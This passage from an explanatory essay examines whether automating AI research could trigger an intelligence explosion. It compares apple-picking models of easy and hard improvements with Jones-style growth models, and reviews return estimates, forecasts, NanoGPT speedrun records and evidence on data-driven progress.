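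A field of that shape combines the features of the other two. For example, let F(λ) = 3λ² − 2λ³ up to height 1, with nothing above, and keep b at 1.2. The density condition holds between heights of 0.17 and 0.83. Agents below 0.37 make no progress. Agents that start at 0.4 reach 0.42, 0.46, 0.53, 0.66, 0.87 and 1.14 in successive generations, and then stop at 1.2. Their gains start small, grow for five generations, and end one generation after the largest.

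### What early returns can show

Ord argues that returns to AI research over a limited period can't settle which of these paths lies ahead, because what happens later depends on returns at levels of ability that nobody has reached yet. He treats present returns as weak evidence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes the same distinction in its definitions. It counts a software intelligence explosion only if the technology's growth rate keeps rising at a sustained rate as the technology advances without limit, so a temporary rise doesn't qualify. The bottom-heavy path would fail this test, even though it would look like an explosion in its second generation.

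*An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a forum post responding to Cunningham and Shetty, argues that present agents will have diminishing returns because they can't do all of AI research, even if agents that could do all of it would set off an intelligence explosion. An experiment run now or in the next year or two could therefore be falsely reassuring.

The top-heavy field supports this argument, since agents stall at 0.8 and accelerate at 0.9. But the change comes at a different point in the dynamic model than in the post. The threshold in the top-heavy example is 0.83, so agents begin to accelerate on their own while some improvements are still within reach of people but not of agents. Early experiments can also mislead in the other direction, as in the bottom-heavy field, where the first two generations give far too optimistic a picture.

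The trend in returns may be more informative than their level. As agents get better, the feedback from each further gain should weaken in a bottom-heavy field and strengthen in a top-heavy one. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that a one-unit rise in a general index of AI ability has recently raised the productivity of AI research by about 9 percent, and that the feedback would sustain itself if that figure reached 15 percent. They see ample evidence that the figure has been increasing.

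Taken at face value, an increasing return fits a top-heavy field, or the lower part of one with a thick middle, better than a bottom-heavy one. But the estimate rests mostly on how much engineers say AI speeds them up. The estimated return could increase because people have learned to use agents well or because labs spend more on running them, even if the available improvements haven't changed. In a METR note about the paper, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill list several reasons why an acceleration might not last, including abilities that help with only some algorithms and shortages of data and compute. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

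### The units of height

Cunningham and Shetty assume, without defending it, that the next generation's reach is linear in the share of improvements found. Some indirect support comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who report that AI ability, as measured by an index from the research group Epoch AI, has risen by a roughly constant amount each time training compute has multiplied by a given factor. A better algorithm has much the same effect as more compute. If every improvement raises efficiency by the same percentage, twice as many improvements give twice as many doublings of efficiency, and so about twice the rise in the index. Reach would then be linear in improvements, provided that height is also measured in units of that index.

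Two parts of this argument are doubtful. Improvements differ greatly in size, and their gains partly overlap, as Gundlach and colleagues found. Algorithms may also help more at large scale than at small scale, in which case evidence about compute doesn't apply directly to algorithms.

Changing this assumption can reverse the conclusions. If reach rose only with the square root of the improvements found, agents in the top-heavy field would gain a steady 20 percent per generation, with no threshold or stall. If it rose with the square, the bottom-heavy field would behave in exactly the same way, with no ceiling. Someone who could observe only the agents' reach could not tell these two fields apart.

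So far, heights only rank improvements from easy to hard, so one could stretch or squeeze the scale until any field looked evenly spread. The thresholds and ceilings would still separate the same agents, because a better agent is better on every scale. But whether each rise is larger than the last depends on the scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly. Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so the programs' odds of beating a given opponent have grown exponentially.

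Cunningham and Shetty suggest one concrete unit, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete about half the time. Progress is explosive, in their terms, if each doubling of the time horizon improves agents' research enough to produce more than one doubling in the next generation. One unit of height is then one doubling, and one could in principle measure the density condition. Ord doubts that the time horizon is the right scale, because it could go to infinity if an agent became perfectly reliable at the tasks in the test while still lacking other abilities that research needs.

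### Generations and months

The model counts generations and leaves out how long each one takes. If generations get shorter, they can hide a slowdown. Suppose the first generation in the bottom-heavy field takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the last. Reach then rises by 0.02 a month in the first generation, 0.06 in the second, 0.10 in the third and 0.12 in the fourth. Progress per generation peaks at the second, but progress per month is still increasing at the fourth, when reach is already most of the way to its ceiling.

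Ord calls this interval the generation time and argues that most models neglect it. A process that improves in steps can reach infinity by a given date only if it completes infinitely many steps by then, so the steps must shorten fast enough for their total length to be finite. Ability must also have no ceiling. If the first generation took twelve months and each later one took half as long as the one before, all the generations together would take two years. By then, the ability of agents in the bottom-heavy field would approach 1.44, and that of agents in the top-heavy field that started above the threshold would go to infinity.

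If every generation takes the same time, even the top-heavy field produces no intelligence explosion in the strict sense of infinite ability in finite time. Its reach still grows as a double exponential, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Agents can redesign their own software in seconds, but he expects those gains to run out quickly unless the underlying model also improves, and training a better model takes months.

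## What do growth models with a single measure of diminishing returns leave out?

Most economic models of an intelligence explosion represent a whole field by one number, its efficiency, and use a second number for how quickly further gains get harder. They don't track which improvements remain. Charles Jones introduced the usual form of these models in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. When economists apply it to AI, they ask whether AI systems add research effort faster than the research gets harder.

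### The Jones model

Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms, meaning how little compute they need to reach a given level of ability, and let R be the current research effort. In the Jones model,

growth rate of A = c·R^γ·A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent γ is usually below 1, because people who do research at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If γ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress 1.5 times as fast. The fishing-out exponent, β, measures how quickly further gains get harder. If β is 0.5, the same effort produces half the growth rate once efficiency has quadrupled.

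The return to research, r, is γ/β, or 1.2 with these values. When effort and efficiency both grow steadily, efficiency grows r times as fast as effort, so economists can estimate r from their two growth rates.

Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(γ−β), which rises with A if γ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is above 1. In that case, as Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains, efficiency goes to infinity in finite time.

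Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. A single AI researcher doubles its efficiency after two papers, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, the first three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress explodes, with efficiency becoming infinite after eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but r is about 0.6 in the first and 1.7 in the second.

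A return below 1 can still allow fast progress for a while. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, efficiency would improve about 30-fold within a year.

The sharp threshold at r = 1 comes partly from the choice of equation. Ord points out that a power of A is a convenient form, but only one of many. If A grew at a rate proportional to A·log(A), it would eventually outgrow every exponential without reaching infinity in finite time.

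Ord also notes that these equations describe an explosion of labour more than one of intelligence, because higher efficiency only increases the number of AI researchers. In apple-picking terms, the Jones model adds robots of the same height, while the dynamic apple-picking model makes each generation taller. Ord treats the labour explosion as something of a lower bound, since a lab could also use the efficiency gains to make its AI researchers more intelligent.

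### Estimates of the return

For the US economy as a whole, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found a return of about 0.32. Epoch AI got 0.25 when it repeated their analysis. If AI research were like average research, progress would slow down after full automation with fixed compute.

Returns in software appear to be higher. The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers estimate how much each accepted change adds to its playing strength. Ege Erdil and colleagues, whose work Epoch AI summarises, converted these gains into equivalent increases in computing time and measured effort by the number of tests the developers ran. For four other kinds of software, they had only the average rate at which efficiency grew, which they compared with the number of people publishing in the field.

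| Field | Measure of progress | Measure of effort | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | Gains in strength, as computing time | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 |
| Linear programming | Solver efficiency | Authors | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | Compute needed for training | Authors | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Data needed for training | Authors | 1.6 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | Solver efficiency | Authors | 3.5 |

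None of these results is clearly on one side of 1. The standard error for chess is 0.15, and the range for computer vision is 0.8 to 2.4. Some also measure the wrong kind of efficiency for the growth model. The number of AI researchers a lab can run depends on the compute needed to run an AI model, but the computer vision figure is based on the compute needed to train one.

Researchers have to adjust these figures heavily to make a forecast. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts with the 1.4 for computer vision. It doubles this to 2.8, because more efficient training can also produce more capable models, and raises it to 4 to include improvements made after pre-training. It then lowers the figure to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick the easy improvements that each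 new scale of hardware makes available. Finally, it lowers the figure to 1.2 to account for returns getting worse by 2030.

Forethought puts a range of 0.4 to 3.6 around this estimate and concludes that there is about a 60 percent chance that progress would accelerate. That probability follows from the range, since 58 percent of it on a logarithmic scale lies above 1, the threshold for acceleration. The adjustments are mostly judgement calls, and any one of the larger ones could move the median below 1.

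The cut for experimental compute is the most disputed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If thinking contributes to progress in proportion to its cost, and compute for experiments is fixed, only a third of the return is left. Only the table's estimate for SAT solvers would then stay above 1. Forethought makes a much smaller cut, from 4 to 3. It argues that labs haven't been able to run more of the most important experiments as their compute has grown, because these experiments are about as large as the training runs of the best models, which have grown too.

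### The distribution of ideas behind a constant return

All these estimates assume that r stays constant, at least for a while. In 1997, the economist Samuel Kortum showed how a search for ideas could produce a constant r. In his model, researchers draw ideas at random and use the best one they have found so far.

Suppose the quality of ideas follows a Pareto distribution, so that the chance an idea is better than x is x^(−θ). A smaller θ means that exceptional ideas are more common. Among N ideas, about one will be better than N^(1/θ), so the quality of the best idea grows roughly in proportion to N^(1/θ). Doubling the number of ideas multiplies the quality of the best one by 2.4 if θ is 0.8, and by 1.4 if θ is 2. The return to research is 1/θ, which is 1.25 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

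This search behaves like the Jones model because successes become rarer while the average proportional improvement from each success stays the same. Once researchers have an idea of quality A, the chance that the next draw beats it is A^(−θ), so θ serves as the fishing-out exponent. When a draw succeeds, its proportional improvement over the previous best doesn't depend on A. With θ at 0.8, half of successful draws at any stage of the search multiply the previous best by at least 2.4.

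If exceptional ideas are much rarer, no constant r can describe the search. Suppose the chance of an idea better than x is e^(−x), an exponential distribution. The quality of the best of N ideas then grows only as ln N. Going from 1,000 draws to 2,000 improves the best result by 10 percent, but going from one million to two million improves it by only 5 percent. The return falls from 0.14 after 1,000 draws to 0.07 after a million. A return estimated from the early years of such a field would therefore be too high for the later ones.

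The units can determine which of the two distributions applies. If the logarithm of efficiency has an exponential distribution, efficiency itself has a Pareto distribution. So a field could have a constant return when we measure efficiency and a steadily falling one when we use a logarithmic measure, such as an Elo rating.

For comparing people with agents, the more important assumption in Kortum's model is that everyone draws ideas from the same distribution. An idea is hard to find only because it is rare, so an agent that makes ten draws for every one a person makes will find whatever ten people would have found, including the best ideas. The model therefore leaves out what might be agents' main weakness, that they may be unable to find some ideas however many draws they make. It also treats ideas as independent draws. Cunningham argues that AI's predictions about what will work are useless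 in that case, so the model also leaves out any advantage agents might have in predicting which ideas will work.

### Two fields with the same efficiency

Cunningham and Shetty call Kortum's random landscape "degenerate" because a searcher there needs to know only the current level of efficiency to judge the prospects for further improvement. On most landscapes a searcher needs to know more, because two algorithms can be equally efficient while one has many small improvements close by and the other needs a new approach.

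Imagine two copies of the bottom-heavy field from the earlier examples, where agents can reach four fifths of the improvements. People have found three quarters of the improvements in one copy, and agents have found three quarters in the other. If all improvements are the same size, both copies are equally efficient, and a Jones model would predict the same future for both.

That prediction is right for people. A quarter of the original improvements remain in each copy, and people find them at the same rate. But agents can still reach a fifth of the original improvements in the copy where people did the work, and only a twentieth in the copy where agents did it. With the next dollar spent on them, agents would therefore find four times as many improvements in the copy where people did the work.

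Human research records can't show this difference in advance. In the static apple-picking model, people progress equally fast in bottom-heavy and top-heavy fields, so an economist would estimate the same r for both from human work.

This means the estimates could be too high or too low for agents. Agents may run out of improvements much sooner than we would expect from a return of 1.2, because people made many past improvements that agents couldn't have found. Agents may also do better than we would expect from the human record, as the Station agent did when it found the window_size bug. A measured r of 1.2 describes how fast returns have diminished for people. To apply it to agents, we also have to assume that agents and people can find the same things.

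### The apple-picking model inside the Jones model

Cunningham and Shetty show that one can combine the two models by choosing a suitable link between improvements and efficiency. If a is the share of improvements found, they set

efficiency = [ln(1/(1 − a))]^r

When people work alone, the share left after spending x is exp(−s_H·x), so efficiency is (s_H·x)^r. Every doubling of spending multiplies it by the same factor, which is what the Jones model requires. When agents work alone, the formula becomes

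efficiency = [ln(1/(1 − F + F·exp(−s_A·x)))]^r

and it can never exceed [ln(1/(1 − F))]^r. The agents' return starts near r and falls towards zero.

The table below uses a return of 1.25 and, as before, agents that search five times as fast as people for the same money. It sets the efficiency that people reach with one unit of spending to 1.

| Spending | People alone, either field | Agents alone, bottom-heavy field | Agents alone, top-heavy field |
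|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 1.23 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 1.71 | 0.27 |
| 1.6 | 1.80 | 1.81 | 0.28 |
| 3.2 | 4.28 | 1.81 | 0.28 |

For people, doubling spending always multiplies efficiency by 2.4. For agents in the bottom-heavy field, the first doubling in the table multiplies efficiency by 2.2, but the doubling from 0.8 to 1.6 raises it by only 6 percent. Someone who measured the agents' return only on small budgets would conclude that it was well above 1.

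The formula combines a fixed stock of improvements with efficiency that has no upper limit, so it has to make the last improvements worth more and more. Going from 90 to 99 percent of the improvements multiplies efficiency by 2.4. This makes agents that miss the hardest improvements look very weak. If the hardest improvements were no larger than the others, missing them would matter less, but human returns would no longer be constant.

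### Partial and full automation

A good defense of the single-number models is that the ceiling disappears once agents match people at every height. F is then 1, and the agents' efficiency becomes (s_A·x)^r, so agents have the same constant return as people. Forethought's estimates concern AI systems that can do every part of AI research. The distinction between easy and hard improvements no longer limits what such systems can find, and the question is again whether r is above 1.

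The reply depends on the match being complete. With a return of 1.25, the ceiling on the table's scale is 6.7 for agents that can reach 99 percent of the improvements and 11.2 for agents that can reach 99.9 percent. The ceiling rises quite slowly even when almost nothing is out of reach, though this is partly because the formula gives the last improvements a high value.

Agents that don't yet match people will have made many of the easy improvements by the time full automation arrives. Forethought acknowledges that its main simulation will overestimate the explosion as a result. In a variant where automation builds up gradually, Forethought still finds that software improvements would probably compress more than three years of AI progress into one. But the variant keeps a single measure of software, so it can't represent a period in which agents have made all the improvements they can while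 harder ones remain.

Full automation isn't necessary for acceleration, though. In the dynamic apple-picking model, agents in the top-heavy field began to accelerate on their own before they matched people. Models with a single measure of diminishing returns can therefore underestimate progress before full automation as well as overestimate it.

Other economic models do cover partial automation, but they divide research into tasks instead of improvements. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, finds that the effect of AI on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of bottlenecks. (He is not the Charles Jones who wrote the growth model.)

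Predictions differ considerably depending on whether AI completes tasks or finds improvements. If AI instantly completes tasks that used to take up four fifths of the time in every project, and people need as long as before for the rest, research permanently runs five times as fast. If AI instead instantly finds four fifths of the improvements in a field, people get only a one-time jump, worth 1.61 units of spending.

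The difference is that tasks recur with every project, while an improvement can be found only once. AI research has some of both. Every new idea needs code, so an agent that writes code well will be useful each time. But an agent that tunes a learning rate leaves less tuning for the next agent, unless new discoveries change the training recipe. The more of an agent's contribution comes from recurring work, the better the Jones model should describe it.

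### A calibration from September 2026

The threshold of 15 percent per index point that Cunningham and colleagues estimate comes from a Jones-type model of present AI systems, which help with research without doing all of it. The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. In their model, AI progress is self-sustaining if

r × (gain in research productivity per index point) × (index points per gain in efficiency) > 1

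with both gains on a logarithmic scale. They take r to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. From the relation between training compute and index scores, they estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With r at 1, those 4.5 points must at least double research productivity, which comes to about 15 percent per point.

To estimate how much each point has raised productivity, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower and was released by Anthropic in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point. To meet the 15 percent threshold, those 16 points would have needed to make researchers more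 than nine times as productive.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high because it is the engineers' own estimate, so 9 percent is closer to a maximum than to a best guess. The 9 percent is also an average over the whole period, so a point gained now could be worth more.

The result depends heavily on r. If r were 1.8 instead of 1, which is within Forethought's range, the threshold would be below 9 percent and the reported gain would already be enough. But there is some reason to think r is lower than 1. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing much faster than threefold a year and progress has not sped up to match, each unit of input is achieving less.

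The calibration also assumes that human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute combine into a single quantity of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues explain that this lets them use data about human research to predict what AI research will do. This doesn't hold in the apple-picking model, where an hour of agent work and an hour of human work leave different improvements still to be found. If agents are mostly finding easy improvements, the 9 percent could fall as these run out, even while engineers become more enthusiastic about each new AI model. The paper lists this possibility among the best evidence against acceleration.

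### Can present growth continue?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily fooled fish near the surface are caught first. He argues that this depletion is "a feature of problems, not agents", so putting AI systems in charge of research will not remove it. Even a small decline in research productivity would compound into a very large one over many cycles of self-improvement.

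Thorstad is right that AI researchers will use up the easier ideas too, although better agents can also reach ideas that earlier ones couldn't. But falling productivity does not by itself imply a return below 1. One of his main examples is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold, so researchers needed 18 times the effort to keep up the pace. Effort doubled just over four times while the number of transistors doubled more than 21 times, a return of about 5. Forethought reports similar returns for computing hardware, about 7 over the long run and 5 for graphics chips.

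Thorstad would answer that growth in transistors is not the same as growth in intelligence. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear gains in performance. This is a serious problem for the claim that intelligence itself will grow as fast as efficiency. It is less of a problem for the Jones model with full automation, which only requires that more efficient algorithms let more AI researchers run at once.

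Thorstad's argument about sustained growth is harder to answer. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and one well-known model of the period predicted an infinite population by 2026, but growth slowed. Like Ord, Thorstad therefore doubts that high returns so far show what will happen as AI improves by many orders of magnitude. He makes this objection to the philosopher David Chalmers, whose only example in support of proportional returns was Alan Turing and the computer. Turing worked at the beginning of the field, when most of the easy discoveries were still available.

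Forethought's later model incorporates much of this. It assumes that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. Starting from 1.2, r drops below 1 after only a sixth of the doublings needed to reach those limits, and progress then begins to slow. The model still gives about a 60 percent chance of three years of progress in a single year, and about a 20 percent chance of ten. Thorstad is arguing against a stronger claim, that growth will continue until machines exceed people by as much as people exceed mice, so one can accept his case and still expect a short, large acceleration.

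Recent forecasts have moved towards such an acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They roughly define this as an AI system that a company would rather have than the world's best human researchers without any AI. Less than three months earlier, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported that their forecasts had barely changed. At the time, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, gave even odds that such a system would arrive before 2029.

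METR's finding that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before changed their minds. According to a Chinese press report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on an internal index of benchmarks, and have gained about 29 a year since October 2025. The report also gives a range for the speedup, from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR estimates the difficulty of the tests. It adds that METR guesses AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, which would mean that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

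This is stronger evidence than a survey of engineers, because it measures the progress of the models themselves. But it doesn't directly contradict the calibration. If AI increases research effort, progress speeds up at once, even when r is below 1. The threshold determines whether progress keeps accelerating as the remaining improvements get harder and only further gains in AI ability can make up for it. The definition of self-sustaining acceleration also requires fixed compute and staff, and Anthropic's were not fixed during this period.

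Cunningham and Shetty point out that an earlier AI Futures model includes the research judgement of both people and AI but still describes the state of the field by software efficiency alone. Like the other single-number models, it therefore can't distinguish agents that are using up a stock of easy improvements from agents that are reaching harder ones.

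## What does the record of human research show about easy and hard improvements?

Records of past research leave out improvements that nobody has found, so they can't directly measure how many of a field's possible improvements are within reach. They can show how large past improvements were, how obvious they looked and how much work they took. The NanoGPT speedrun is a good first example because each entry includes its code, its running time and often a note on where the idea came from.

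### The contest

The speedrun began in May 2024 with a copy of the smallest GPT-2, a language model with 124 million adjustable weights. It took 45 minutes to train on eight Nvidia H100 chips. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) requires the model to reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text, using the same hardware. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Results vary from run to run, so contestants must submit enough runs to rule out luck at the 1 percent significance level. They may change almost anything except the stream of training text.

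By January 2025 the record was down to three minutes, and the model needed 0.73 billion tokens of text instead of 10 billion. The record then stayed near three minutes until July, and at least one observer thought the contest had saturated. Over the next three months the record fell another 20 percent.

*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes behind this drop, each worth between half a second and four seconds. Its author, whose job was unrelated to AI, found most of them as a hobby after six months of looking at language models, and calls them "pretty surface level". One change, using 56 or 72 settings of a certain kind instead of 64, saved about a second and a half for reasons the author doesn't fully understand. The record had fallen to 1.43 minutes by March 2026, so such improvements clearly hadn't run out when it paused at three minutes.

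### How obvious the ideas were

METR's April 2026 review of the first 77 records sorted them into four levels of depth.

| Depth | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | New research that others adopt widely | The Muon optimizer (record 3) |
| Deep | A novel idea, or a non-obvious use of one from elsewhere | Bigram Hash Embedding, which gives each layer information about pairs of tokens (record 62) |
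| Moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | Changing the batch size in three phases during training (record 46) |
| Shallow | Using a library or tuning a setting | Upgrading PyTorch, the software that runs the training (record 7) |

Speedups multiply, so they are best compared on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the 21-fold gain from shallow and moderate changes makes up nearly nine tenths of the total. All the deep changes together, including Muon, contributed a factor of about 1.5.

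These figures measure speedup, not the number of improvements, and they cover only ideas that worked, so they don't establish that the field is bottom-heavy. If people take the easy ideas first, many hard ones could remain.

The ratings also cover only the last step of each discovery. Importing FlexAttention in record 12 was easy because PyTorch's developers had already built it. A contestant who had to invent an equivalent would have needed to do much harder work for the same gain.

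METR sorted the contest's records by origin and found that imported techniques had made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ones 3.0 times and invented ones 1.6 times. On a logarithmic scale, inventions account for about a seventh of the total speedup. The rest depends on earlier research, whose cost and difficulty the contest doesn't record. Publishing an idea makes it easier to reach for everyone who comes later, so a field that can borrow from a large literature can look bottom-heavy until it has used that literature up.

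Another problem is how to divide credit between an improvement and later ones that depend on it. The first version of Muon made training 1.26 times as fast. Two later records, which refined Muon and spread its work across the chips, added factors of 1.12 and 1.16. If we also credit Muon with these gains, which would have been impossible without it, its contribution rises to a factor of about 1.6.

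Muon was also more incremental than the word "breakthrough" suggests. Jordan traces its central mathematical step to a draft by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse. He and his collaborators found many of the other design choices through experiments in an earlier speedrun for image classifiers. An agent that could only borrow ideas and tune them might have managed several of these steps, but it is much less clear whether it would have seen that they belonged together.

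### What 1 percent costs

Speedups have become more expensive, as we would expect if the easy improvements were running out. In a second study, from July 2026, METR estimated the human labour behind all 82 records set up to April. Until about record 19, in January 2025, each 1 percent speedup cost around $200. Since then, each has taken about 16 hours of work, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR uses this cost as a benchmark for agents, whose best runs gained 1 to 1.5 percent.

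The twelvefold rise came when contestants had caught up with published research and had to contribute more of their own ideas, so it is little evidence of how hard the early ideas were to discover. More surprisingly, the effort needed for each improvement then stayed level while training time fell by half. In the Jones model, this would mean a fishing-out exponent close to zero, though METR doubts that it would stay there over a wider range.

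These figures rest on thin evidence. METR interviewed two contributors, who between them had worked on 25 of the records, and asked about six in detail. They remembered spending 142 hours on changes that saved 9.8 percent in total, or about 14 hours per 1 percent. The time varied widely between changes. One idea from an existing paper required changing a single line and took about 4 hours per 1 percent, while another took 16 hours and saved only 0.3 percent, or about 53 hours per 1 percent.

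For the other records, METR had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, estimate the hours from the code and the discussion. Its estimates came to 10 hours per 1 percent. They were too low for the six records from the interviews, so METR multiplied all of the model's estimates by 1.58, which gives 16 hours. The model's estimates and the interviews therefore don't independently confirm each other. METR's uncertainty about the correction alone gives a range of about 11 to 26 hours.

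The judge was also poor at telling which records took a lot of work and which took little. A contributor reported spending 40 hours on record 46, much of it reading, but the judge estimated about seven from a small change to the code. Estimates this rough could look level over time even if the actual hours per record were rising, and METR calls its own conclusion about stability very weak.

Even if the effort per improvement really was stable, the remaining ideas could still be harder than the old ones. Both contributors said that their tools and intuitions had improved while ideas became scarcer, and that the two effects roughly cancelled out. In the apple-picking model, the apples were getting higher on average, but people were also getting better at searching.

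The total also leaves out much of the human effort. One contributor estimated that he spent about 500 hours over the year on background thinking and conversations. Spread over his 18 records, that adds about 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contributors reported for the six records.

METR's eightfold difference in effort between invented and imported changes should be treated with particular caution. It comes from a judge whose instructions said that techniques classified as invented had probably taken substantial time, so it partly reflects that assumption. The interviews show no such gap. The three records that drew on published work took about 17 hours per 1 percent, and the other three took about 13. Inventing probably does take more effort than copying, especially if we include the early imports, but the factor of eight isn't a reliable measure of how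 much more.

### A few ideas at large scale

No single idea accounts for most of the speedrun's gains. The largest step after the start, a bundle of four changes in record 5, made training 1.47 times as fast, which is about a ninth of the total speedup on a logarithmic scale. Since record 19, no contribution has exceeded 8 percent.

Research on larger models has found something very different. Gundlach and colleagues began by removing components from a small modern Transformer one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most components saved little compute, and even the best, such as a better optimizer, reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

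They then trained an LSTM, a modern Transformer, and a "retro" Transformer without four of the refinements made since 2017, each at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. As they grew, the two Transformers improved at almost the same rate, so the refinements helped about as much at every size. The LSTM fell further behind. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

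The researchers extended these trends to the compute of large training runs in 2023:

| Innovation | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352x |
| Corrected balance between model size and data ("Chinchilla" scaling) | 3.7x |
| Everything else they included | 2.6x |
| Total | about 3,360x |

The first row accounts for 72 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. For much smaller training runs, of 10^16 arithmetic operations, they estimate that all algorithmic progress may come to only about 20x.

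A gain that grows with compute can look like a series of new discoveries. Suppose a lab keeps training the same kind of Transformer on more and more compute. Its efficiency appears to rise by about 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer. Both measurements are correct, but the first makes it look as if researchers are finding something new every year.

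The speedrun would miss most of this because its training runs are small and last only minutes. An idea that helped only in much larger runs would never set a record. Some record-setting ideas may also be of little use outside the contest. Jordan agrees that several tricks are unlikely to scale, but reports that the October 2024 recipe trained a twelve-times-larger model 2.5 times more cheaply than the standard method. On the small model, the same recipe was about three and a half times as fast as the starting point, so much of the gain carried over.

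How easy an idea is to find also depends partly on the searcher's compute. The value of the Chinchilla correction was hard to see in small experiments, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that large experiments can make an idea obvious. If the Transformer were still undiscovered in 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly miss it. A field that is top-heavy for agents with small compute budgets may therefore be less so for agents with large ones.

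The exact multiples are less certain than the general pattern. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so the estimates for 2023 extend the trend by about five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and a similar effort might have improved the LSTM results. On the other hand, Forethought cites later work suggesting that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, have a greater advantage at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues treated that advantage as a constant factor of two, so they may have understated how much progress depends on scale.

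We know much less about the improvements that AI companies keep to themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that labs frequently find gains of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x and every once in a while 10x. About 13 of the smallest gains compound to one of the largest, so whether small or large ideas contribute more depends on how often each appears, which he didn't quantify. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), which quotes him, suggests that some gains may be double-counted. For example, if new chips cause a lab's hardware utilisation to drop from 60 to 40 percent, engineers who restore it have achieved a 1.5x gain, even though utilisation has only returned to its earlier level.

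### Progress from better data

Neither the speedrun nor the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues tested better training data, which may be the largest source of recent progress. Beren Millidge argued for this view in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). He observed that Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has nearly the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better, and he attributed the difference mostly to data that developers had chosen or written for the tasks they wanted the model to do. He said he was arguing from experience, without detailed evidence, and suggested training old and new designs on old and new data to settle the matter.

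*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026 by Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han, describes a small experiment on this question. They took one public model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At the largest compute budget, 10^19 operations, switching to the newer data improved results as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and switching to the newer recipes improved them as much as using 3.7 times the compute. Data therefore contributed about two thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so better data helped old recipes about as much as new ones.

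This is consistent with the Transformer being important, because even the oldest recipe in the comparison, GPT-2, used it. Both experiments suggest that design changes since then have improved efficiency fairly modestly. But the factor of 12 may not hold for the largest models. A small model can store little of its training text, so careful selection helps it a great deal, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. The results also depend on the choice of tests. The Pile, a broad collection that includes computer code and patents, did worse than the older web text, probably because little of that material helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English.

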